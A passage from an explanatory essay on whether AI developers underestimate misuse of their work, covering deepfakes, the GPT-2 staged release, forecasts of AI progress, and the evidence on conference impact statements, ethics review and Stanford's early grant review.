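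A developer may also go ahead on principle. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, opposes licences that forbid particular uses, even torture. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) explains that the foundation thinks such bans are unenforceable and that programmers would give up on open-source software if they had to obey hundreds of different ethical conditions. A developer who accepts this can judge the harm correctly and still think that freedom matters more, which underweights the harm only if the victims deserve more weight than the developer gives them.

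The interviews took place after the misuse was notorious, so they can't show what the developers had predicted. Widder and colleagues chose this project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics, so other deepfake developers probably worried less. According to one leader, a competing project linked directly to a pornography site.

### Drug discovery

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is the clearest case of builders overlooking misuse. Its scientists said nobody had prompted them to think about it before the conference invitation. In a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they wrote, "We are not trained to consider it." They added that machine-learning research doesn't require it either.

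The scientists already knew enough to recognize the risk. Once they had to think about misuse, they could show within hours that their software was open to it. They recommended better ethical training for science students, especially in computing, and discussion of misuse in grant applications, both of which would help with harms that people overlook. They also suggested that developers keep control of their models by offering them through an online service instead of handing over the software. This could help even with harms that everyone knows about.

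But nobody made the molecules, so there is no outcome to compare with a prediction. If von Csefalvay is right that the danger was overblown, the scientists went from overlooking a harm to overestimating it, as can happen to anyone who discovers a frightening idea late and suddenly.

### A model too dangerous to release?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and published a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It then released larger versions in stages, which left time between releases to analyse risks and benefits, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

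By August the company had released a version with 774 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and it planned to release the full model, with 1.5 billion, a few months later. Few developers say in advance what evidence would change their plans, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that malicious use of the 774-million version or new findings from a research partner could change this one.

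OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Even so, OpenAI's report on the release process judged the threat from less skilled attackers to be less immediate than the company had thought.

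OpenAI probably overestimated the short-term danger, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The company reported that it had found no misuse on the same day it released the full model, so its nine months of monitoring had mostly covered the smaller versions. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72), so the smaller versions were a reasonable guide in that respect.

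OpenAI could also have missed misuse. Its detection program recognised about 95% of text from the full GPT-2 model. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote 100 out of every 100,000 posts on a website. The program would flag 95 of those 100 posts, along with about 5,000 written by people, so fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. OpenAI considered the program too inaccurate to use alone. The company expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent, but it couldn't test that prediction in nine months with GPT-2.

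### The charge that companies exaggerate

Howard's (2019) *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* summarised the complaints of many academics who worked on language technology. They thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected that OpenAI was holding it back only to attract media attention. The decision did attract coverage, and The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, described a flurry of reports that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release".

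Others thought the caution was justified. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that comparisons with Photoshop overlooked how much people now relied on social media for the truth. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

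Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. On this view, OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was a rehearsal, so the absence of misuse doesn't count against it. But people who hear a warning and later see no misuse may take the next warning less seriously.

The broader charge is that warnings about AI serve the companies that issue them. A company that calls its model dangerous also tells investors that the model is powerful. It may also win regulations that only large companies can afford to follow.

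A company can benefit from a true warning, so a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that it exaggerated. Many people with no shares in AI companies have the same worries, and company leaders reportedly express them in private too. The charge of self-interested exaggeration is most plausible for dangers that make a model sound impressive, such as weapon design. If companies warned about those dangers much more than the evidence supports, and about fraud or fake pornography much less than it supports, that would be a sign of self-interest. The GPT-2 case doesn't settle the matter, because holding the model back both brought OpenAI publicity and gave it time to study the risks.

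### Forecasts of progress

Company leaders' predictions about what AI will be able to do have turned out fairly accurate, which counts against the idea that they merely hype their products. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

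| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on a standing panel | By the end of 2026, AI completes tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability | April 2026 |
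| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | No large effects on economic output or employment by now | Correct |

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them concern mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced especially fast. Still, the researchers' median forecast for open problems in mathematics was decades too late, which is hard to explain by his choice of forecasts.

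Mistakes like this could lead researchers to underestimate misuse even if they have no wish to protect their work. Someone who doesn't expect a capability until the 2050s has little reason to warn about criminals using it in the 2020s. The results also weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts about catastrophes, because the superforecasters, who gave much lower estimates of the danger, also underestimated the technology.

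However, we can't infer how well people forecast harm from how well they forecast capability. In the last row of the table, AI progressed much faster than most forecasters expected, but they were right that output and employment would barely change. A new ability affects the world only after people adopt it, and misuse also requires someone who wants to cause harm and defences that fail to stop them.

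Ruth's 2% estimate for an attack with her flaw-finding tool can be split into two figures. Suppose that, before the tool worked, she put the chance that it ever would at 20% and the chance that criminals would then use it for an attack at 10%. If the tool works, her first figure was too low. With her second figure unchanged, the expected harm rises from $10 million to $50 million, which is 10% of $500 million. But if the true chance that criminals would use a working tool was only 2%, her two errors cancel out and the expected harm is still $10 million. Todd's scores test only the first figure.

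### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was easier to predict than it was, once we know what happened. It now seems obvious that face-swapping software would lead to fake pornography. It may well have been obvious at the time, but we can't tell that from how obvious it seems now. If GPT-2 had caused a wave of fraud, the academics who dismissed OpenAI's fears would look reckless today, even though they would have said the same things based on the same evidence.

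Choosing cases by their outcome is just as misleading. Suppose 1,000 developers each release a tool like Ruth's, and each correctly estimates a 2% chance that it will lead to a serious attack. About 20 of the tools will lead to one. A journalist who interviews only those 20 developers will find that they all thought an attack very unlikely, and might conclude that the profession underestimates danger. Another journalist who interviews only developers whose warnings came to nothing might conclude that the profession is alarmist.

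Deepfakes and GPT-2 may not be representative cases, because they became famous through the harm deepfakes did and OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. The close reading by Kalluri and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it covered only papers that a patent later cited. Papers that no patent cited might mention people less often.

A fairer study would start with a complete list, such as every paper at one conference or every model that a group of companies released in one year, whether or not anything went wrong. It would need predictions that the builders recorded at the time and that someone could score alongside similar forecasts, such as "there is a 5% chance that criminals will use this to steal over $1 million within five years." A warning like "criminals might misuse this" can't be scored because it can never turn out wrong. The investigators would have to look equally hard for misuse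 of every item, including the obscure ones, and note any precautions that might have prevented it. Ideally, the people judging how good each prediction was wouldn't know what happened next.

The list would also have to be long enough to tell an underestimate from bad luck. If developers put the chance of an attack at 2% per tool, they would expect two attacks among 100 tools, and four could easily be luck. Among 1,000 tools they would expect 20, and 40 would be very hard to explain by luck.

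The impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 would be a good place to start. They are dated and cover a whole conference, and some name possible misuse, though few are specific enough to score against later events. Investigators could trace the papers through later patents, as Kalluri and colleagues did, and through news and court records. No such follow-up of these papers appears to exist. Even a complete set of published papers would leave out projects that researchers abandoned because they foresaw misuse, and those may be the best examples of foresight.

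## Did conference rules on impact statements and ethics review change anything?

Conference rules changed how often authors wrote about the effects of their work. About 90% of NeurIPS papers had an impact statement in 2020, when the conference required one, and about a third had one in 2021, when it didn't. There is much less evidence that the rules changed the research itself. Ethics reviewers persuaded at least one team to promise to replace a dataset. But no study appears to show that a conference rule led researchers to choose a safer project or hold back a dangerous result.

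### How the rules developed

In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018), Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed a change to peer review. They wanted authors to discuss both the good and the bad consequences of their research in the papers they submit, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022).

NeurIPS introduced such a requirement two years later. In the 2020 call for papers, which Ofer quoted on the discussion site LessWrong, the organisers asked authors to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes". They also warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science. But they said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, as Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) note in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. Authors therefore had to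 include a statement, but they risked little if it was poor.

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers replaced the required impact statement with a checklist. They still encouraged authors to discuss negative effects, but authors could omit that discussion without risking rejection. ICML, by contrast, had begun to require an impact statement by early 2024. The table compares the two conferences' 2026 rules.

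| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What authors must submit | A completed checklist | A separate impact statement |
| Wording | Does the paper discuss "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts"? | "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work" |
| Shortest acceptable answer | "No" or "N/A", with a sentence or two of explanation | Two ready-made sentences |
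| Who can reject a paper on ethical grounds | The program chairs, in extreme cases | The program chairs, in extreme cases |

ICML provides an impact statement that authors may copy word for word if the consequences of their work are already well known. Authors who use it write that their goal is to advance machine learning and that their work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warns that the statement will be visible if someone later refers the paper to ethics reviewers.

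Both conferences largely excuse papers on general methods from discussing possible harms. In its paper template, NeurIPS tells authors to mention that a better image generator could produce deepfakes, but they needn't mention that a generic training method could help people build deepfake generators faster. ICML's *Research Ethics* also lets authors leave out some speculative uses of general-purpose methods. This is reasonable for a single paper, since its authors can't list everything that others might build with it. But much capability work consists of general methods that make AI better or cheaper, so the rules require the least discussion of research that could affect the most later systems. Ruth would have to discuss criminal misuse in a paper on her flaw-finding tool, but perhaps not in a paper on the training method behind it.

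### A natural experiment

The NeurIPS rules on impact statements changed twice in two years, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Birhane and colleagues found that only two of 100 highly cited papers from before the rules mentioned a possible negative effect. In 2020, when the conference required a statement, about 90% of accepted papers included one, according to data from Ashurst and colleagues. When the statement became optional in 2021, 768 papers (32.9%) included one, according to Liu and colleagues.

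Growing public concern about AI could explain the rise but not the fall a year later, so the requirement is the most likely cause of most of the difference. Still, the comparison has several weaknesses.

The counting methods differed because authors put their statements in a separate section in 2020 but could put them anywhere in 2021. For the 2021 papers, Liu and colleagues used a program to search for phrases such as "societal impact". To check for misses, they read 12 of the 1,566 papers in which the program had found nothing, and none discussed effects on society. A sample of 12 can't rule out a sizeable error. If 22% of the 1,566 papers did contain such a discussion, there would still be a one-in-20 chance of finding none in 12 papers (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even then, the 2021 total would rise only to about 48%, far below 90%.

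The instructions also changed. In 2020, authors with only benefits to report could write about those, but in 2021 the organisers asked for negative effects. Some authors may have considered harms while completing the checklist without writing about them in the paper. There was also no control group, such as a similar conference that kept its requirement in 2021.

Some of the authors who stopped writing statements probably had nothing to report, which would make the fall matter less. Theory and optimisation papers, for example, had the highest opt-out rates in 2020. But those two subjects made up only about 17% of papers that year, and about a quarter of their authors had already opted out. If the mix of subjects was similar in 2021, the overall share would have fallen by only about 13 percentage points, not 57, even if every remaining author in those subjects had stopped. Many authors in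 more applied subjects must also have stopped.

### What authors wrote when they had a choice

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 statements and found that many were still vague, even though their authors had volunteered them. Those in the main text had a median length of 113 words, compared with 136 in 2020.

Although the organisers had asked for negative effects, authors discussed positive ones in 36% of the statements, and only positive ones in some. Most authors who mentioned benefits also discussed harms, which can help readers weigh the two, but authors rarely weighed them themselves. They claimed in only two statements that the benefits would outweigh the harms, and Liu and colleagues found no thorough comparison behind such claims.

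Authors described misuse by malicious people in 14% of the statements. They repeated a few examples, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, though one team mentioned biochemical weapons. If the sample is representative, about 110 accepted papers, or 5% of the total, discussed malicious users.

Few authors did anything about the harms they named. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in 11% of the statements, and had carried one out in 2.2% (five statements). Some proposals were too broad to follow. One team warned that its algorithm could help someone identify and discriminate against minorities. It recommended ensuring that the method "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts", but didn't explain how.

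Even the five completed precautions are weak evidence that the rule made research safer. In one, a team cited the environmental harm of training large models and pointed to its own faster algorithm as the remedy. The algorithm is also capability work, and the team might well have developed it without the rule.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

Ethics review gives outsiders a chance to raise a harm that the authors overlooked or chose not to mention. At NeurIPS in 2021, any ordinary reviewer could flag a paper, and up to two ethics reviewers then usually commented on it. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers.

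Reviewers mostly asked for more text. They recommended adding something, such as a discussion of misuse or details of how the authors obtained their data, in 67% of the reviews and removing something in 6%. For example, one reviewer advised a team to drop experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. About half of the reviews included advice to identify or discuss a problem, and about a quarter included advice on reducing the harm.

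Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews. When they replied to suggestions, they were always open to accepting at least some. One team promised to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, explaining that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had. This is a real change to research, though it concerns the source of the data and not what others might do with the results. Most other promises were to add text, and nobody checked that promises had been kept before accepting a paper, unless its acceptance depended on the changes.

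The public reviews probably make authors look more cooperative than they were. NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers but published those of rejected papers only if the authors agreed, and reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors replied to 140 of all 452 ethics reviews. If both teams counted replies the same way, authors answered 58% of the public reviews but only about 24% of the others (84 of 356). Some authors whose papers were rejected may have known from their scores that they had little chance of acceptance, and so had little reason to reply.

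Ethics reviewers also struggled with harms that were common to a whole field. One wrote that people could misuse a new image-generating method, but that this was true of all such methods and no reason to reject the paper. Singling out one team would be unfair, but reviewers who apply this reasoning to every paper will never object to the danger the papers create together.

### Which papers get reviewed, and which get rejected

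Whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees to test consistency. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time. If both had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on fewer than one on average, so their choices had some basis but were not reliable.

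Ethics reviewers also disagreed. Figures from Bengio, Raji and colleagues imply that, in about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, only one reviewer found an ethical problem, and in about a third, neither did. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers only because they disliked how the results were presented. Others missed papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, which the organisers later found by keyword search.

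The table shows how many papers went through ethics review. The 2020 figures come from Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post that quotes the organisers, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from NeurIPS (2023).

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged or reviewed | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 9,000 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
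| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not reported | Not reported |

The early figures aren't directly comparable. From 2021, ethics reviewers looked at every flagged paper rather than only those likely to be accepted, which brought in many weaker cases. All eight papers with conditions in 2021 eventually met them. The only main-track rejection came after the chairs decided the authors couldn't make the necessary changes in time. The pattern was similar at NAACL, a conference on language technology. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports about 150 flagged papers and seven conditionally accepted papers, one of which was eventually rejected.

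In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) give a slightly higher total of 500 flagged papers for that year. Of the 419 in the main track, 103 had no apparent ethical problem. In a separate track for datasets, they confirmed problems in 31 papers and judged four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The problems concerned matters such as consent, privacy and copying data from websites. These are harms to the people in the data, so an ethics review can be valuable without addressing misuse. In 2023, out of 12,345 submissions, reviewers flagged 76 main-track papers for inappropriate applications or impact, the category closest to misuse.

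The 2023 organisers noted that the share of flagged papers had fallen from 4.4% to 3.8% and saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But they had also started requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific concern. Reviewers had flagged 80 main-track papers without naming one in 2022, so the new requirement alone could have reduced the number of flags.

The threat of rejection seems unlikely to deter many researchers, because reviewers apply it so inconsistently and organisers so rarely carry it out. Rejections could still be rare because the threat keeps researchers from submitting their most troubling papers. The published figures can't rule this out, because they include only submitted papers.

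### How authors saw the task

About 37 of the 50 researchers in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey had submitted a paper in 2020. Of these, 84% wrote their impact statement without help from anyone outside the team, and most spent less than two hours on it. More than three quarters thought the statements played no part in decisions to accept or reject a paper. The sample was small and recruited online, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

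Two hours could be enough to write an impact statement for a paper with few consequences, and almost half of the authors found writing one easy. Others thought they were being asked to speculate, because their theoretical work was far from any application. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Another predicted that the statements would become a formality as people took "inspiration" from earlier papers. But some supporters valued the thinking more than the statement itself, and one wrote that the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

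Respondents were also divided over whether "broader impact" was the right thing to ask for, with 44% in favour and 56% against. Some didn't feel qualified to judge the effects of their work on society, and 92% said examples of good statements would have helped. Better guidance might therefore help authors who are willing but don't know where to begin, though it would do less for those who regard the task as bureaucracy.

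### Help from an AI assistant

In 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues tested another form of help. They offered NeurIPS authors an AI program that compared their checklist answers with their papers and suggested improvements (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). Authors used it on 184 papers and ran it again on 40 of them, which let the team see what had changed.

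In three of the 40 cases, authors changed their answer on societal impact from "N/A" to "Yes". They may have added a discussion of harms or noticed that they already had one. Over half of the explanations that authors revised more than doubled in length.

The trial had no control group, so some authors might have made the same changes without the program. Its users were volunteers, who probably cared more about the checklist than most authors. The program also suggested improvements to at least eight of the 15 answers on every paper, so authors may have written more just to satisfy it. On the question about the conference's code of ethics, its scores varied about as much when it was run repeatedly on the same paper as they did between different papers. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors could raise their scores by inventing justifications. Such a program may remind authors of a question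 they skipped, but a longer answer is poor evidence that they thought harder about it.

### Reflection or boilerplate?

Defenders of the rules argue that the reflection is worthwhile even if the resulting statements are dull. Bengio, Raji and colleagues, who ran the 2021 process, said their aim was "to prompt reflection" and not to police papers. Reflection could especially help researchers notice harms they have overlooked, as the conference invitation did for the scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals.

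But those scientists had to prepare a talk on the subject, while an author at ICML can copy two sentences. Jessica Hullman, who worked on two of the studies of NeurIPS statements, calls many of the statements "fairly vacuous" in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. She argues that authors have little incentive to be frank, often lack the training to judge social effects and may write their statements at the last minute. She suggests that they cite relevant critical research instead of relying on their own impressions. A reader of her post objected that these citations would soon become boilerplate too, as authors copied the same few from one another.

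Writing an impact statement could make authors feel less responsible. Liu and colleagues suggest that authors who repeatedly explain why the effects of their work are beyond their control may come to believe this more strongly. That is plausible, but they didn't measure authors' beliefs before and after writing.

ICML's ready-made impact statement may be accurate for a theoretical proof, where a longer statement would waste time. But an author who never looked for harms, or who is withholding a serious concern, can use the same words. The wording is also so vague that it would be hard to show later that anyone had used it dishonestly.

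No one appears to have published a count of how many ICML papers use this text, though it would be easy to search for because the wording is fixed. Sorting those papers by subject would show whether authors mostly use it for theory or also for work with obvious potential for misuse. In one case, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) left the template's instructions in place of an impact statement in *Tool-Genesis*, a preprint on AI agents that build their own software tools. This may be an oversight that they will correct, and one preprint can't show how common such neglect is.

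### Changing the research

An impact statement can be useful even if it doesn't change any research. For example, if a researcher warns that criminals could use her tool to attack hospitals, the hospitals may fix their systems sooner. That would partly address the problem of researchers withholding what they know about risks. But a researcher who gives too little weight to the harm can describe it accurately and still put the tool online.

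Timing limits what a conference can change. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) points out that conferences enforce their rules only at the end of the research process. By the time Ruth writes her statement, she has built the tool and has only its release left to decide. The NeurIPS checklist requires authors to say whether they describe safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. This question is closer to Ruth's decision than a request to describe possible effects on society, but no study appears to have tested whether it changes what authors release.

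A randomised trial could test whether requiring impact statements has any effect. The reader who objected to Hullman's proposal also suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS authors omit the statement, then comparing the effects of the two groups' work a year later. Effects on society would be hard to measure after a year, but investigators could check whether authors had released their code, added safeguards or warned the makers of vulnerable software, and which projects they took up next. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process.

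The rules may also have changed research indirectly, by encouraging companies and universities to set up their own ethics reviews. Unlike a conference, these institutions can question a project before anyone has built anything. Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their internal reviews. But this claim comes from people who ran that process, and the institutions might have acted anyway as concern about AI grew.

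## Do checks made before the work begins do better?

Early checks can change a project while it is still a plan, which conference rules can't do. More than half of the researchers who answered a survey about Stanford's early review said it had influenced their project's design. The largest measured change comes from heart medicine, where far fewer big trials reported a benefit once researchers had to name their main outcome in advance. But no study appears to show that an early check made AI research harder to misuse.

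If, before Ruth wrote any code, someone had asked her how criminals might use her flaw-finding tool, she might have designed it to run only on systems that users can prove they own. But at that stage she wouldn't have known whether the tool would work, so she and any reviewer would have had less information to judge by.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020, uses money as leverage. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how they designed it with an AI institute at Stanford that awards research grants. The procedure has five steps:

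1. Applicants add a statement of at least a page to their grant proposal. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on merit and sends only those to the ESR.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one who knows the field and one with a different background. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the whole panel discusses the most worrying cases.
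4. The panel clears some proposals with comments and asks the other applicants to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The ESR makes a recommendation, and the institute releases the money. The institute has the final say.

In early statements, applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. They may have been right, but wanting a grant also gave them a reason to think so. The organisers therefore began to require a plan for reducing each risk.

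In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, together 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41.

Panellists raised new risks in 26 of the 35 seed proposals. Ten teams had written about misuse, and panellists raised new concerns about it in eight proposals. If none of those eight came from the ten teams, applicants had left out misuse in 8 of the 18 proposals (44%) where anyone saw a potential for it. They may have overlooked it or kept quiet to protect their grant. Some of the panel's concerns may have been far-fetched, since its job was to find risks.

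### Did the review change the research?

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant researchers, and 58% of respondents said the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, the share was 67%. The survey was small, with replies from only 23 of the 35 projects, and the programme's website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. If the review influenced none of the other 12 projects, the overall share would be about 38% (0.58 × 23 ÷ 35).

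The interviews are more informative, because a project can be "influenced" without changing much. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change. One engineering team that studied buildings made privacy its central research question, and another researcher changed how their project dealt with privacy and misuse. Six said their projects were too new to name a change, though they expected the review to shape later work. Five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said the panel's advice came too late, because the team had already collected its data.

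All this evidence is self-reported. The interviewers came from outside the ESR and the institute, which may have made it easier for researchers to be frank. But there was no comparison group, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues.

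The interviews do suggest why the ESR might work better than a conference statement. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking of "bad ways of using this technology" because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. This fits Kunda's finding that people think more thoroughly when they expect to justify their judgements to others. A NeurIPS author in 2020 could expect little scrutiny of her statement.

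Even so, the panel sometimes accepted promises that would do little to prevent misuse. One team planned AI models for remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites or aircraft. The applicants recognised that authoritarian governments could use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that these governments could already collect the data they needed. They promised to use their own models only for environmental purposes. The panel pointed out that naming a danger doesn't prevent it, but cleared the proposal without requiring a reply. The promise restricts only the applicants, so a secret police force could still copy the method from their paper.

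Another team wanted to develop noninvasive ways of measuring stress at work. The team recognised that oppressive employers and governments could use these methods to monitor people, but the panel sent the proposal back because it had no specific plan for dealing with that risk. The applicants eventually promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper they published on the project. Other developers might copy those protections or leave them out.

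### Later evidence and similar schemes

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, involving more than 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to a letter from the organisers and their colleagues advising the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Misuse was a concern in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias at 80%. These counts of risks raised in the reviews don't show whether the finished research was any safer.

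One case in the letter closely resembles that of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. A Stanford team proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. An example in the ESR's instructions helped the researchers realise that someone could use it to develop poisons. The company's scientists had noticed the same danger only after a conference invitation, when their software was already built. The Stanford team promised to monitor how people used its tool, but the panel asked for stronger measures. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the team found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then developed its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The case is good evidence that asking about harms early can reveal one that researchers had overlooked, but it doesn't show that the tool became harder to misuse.

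The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme had a similar scheme. Applicants completed an ethics checklist, and outside experts screened proposals before funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. The European Research Council can also write applicants' promises into the grant contract when a project raises complex ethical issues, as Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Looking Beyond the IRB*. The funder can then enforce those promises if a researcher later finds them inconvenient.

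In the United States, Congress told the NSF in 2022 to make applicants consider risks to society where relevant. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 19052 (Research ethics)*, set a deadline of August 2024, but the NSF was still collecting advice on how to comply that autumn. The law also lets applicants state that they see no "readily foreseeable" problems, which they could easily copy from one proposal to the next, as ICML authors can with their ready-made impact statement. Waeiss and colleagues, who include organisers of the ESR, similarly warn that reviewing thousands of proposals takes a lot of work and that a larger scheme could become a perfunctory checklist.

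### Software that prompts people to imagine harms

Software could do part of a panel's job more cheaply. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several attempts. AHA!, by Buçinca and colleagues, uses a language model to write examples of how a planned AI system could harm different people. Blip, by Pang and colleagues, collects and sorts online articles about the undesirable consequences of technology, so that researchers can look for ones they hadn't considered. Farsight is for people who build AI applications by writing instructions for a language model. It shows them news reports about similar applications that went wrong, along with a language model's list of possible uses, misuses and harms.

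*Farsight* (2024) reports a randomised study of 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, possible harms from a program that shortens emails. They then practised on a different program with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide based on existing advice. Finally, they listed harms from a program that summarises articles, again without help.

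The Farsight group listed 2.42 more harms on average than it had at the start, the Farsight Lite group listed 3.00 more, and the group with the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. At first, most participants thought about how the program could fail. Afterwards, more of them considered people such as scammers and hackers, and both versions of Farsight encouraged this more than the written guide did.

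To check whether the longer lists were also better, seven people with experience in responsible AI rated how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average ratings didn't change significantly, but the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline in quality.

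The study also didn't measure whether people act on the harms they identify. Participants were told to list as many harms as possible, soon after practising, for programs that weren't their own. The paper does include a fictional example of how someone might use Farsight, in which a teacher, Rosa, abandons her essay-marking application after seeing the harms it might cause.

Such software helps more with harms that researchers overlook than with harms they discount, and Ruth would have to choose to use it. The Google participants were volunteers, but the developers who most need help may be those with the attitude in the title of *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where "RAI" stands for responsible AI.

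Evidence on written impact assessments is similarly scarce. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that few studies have tested them, and its own test took place in a classroom and used two hypothetical chatbots. Deng and colleagues tried a template designed for company researchers on 15 interns over one week.

### Naming the outcome in advance

A much larger change followed a new practice in medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. From 2000, researchers registered these trials in a public database before publishing the results, and had to declare which outcome mattered most.

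| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Registration could produce this change by limiting researchers' freedom to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. A heart trial measures many things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, and some may improve by chance even if the drug is useless. Researchers who choose late can pick one that improved. They can do this without being dishonest, because motivated reasoning can convince them that it was the most important outcome all along.

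In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to make that measure the main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the trials could have counted as successes, not far below the earlier 57%.

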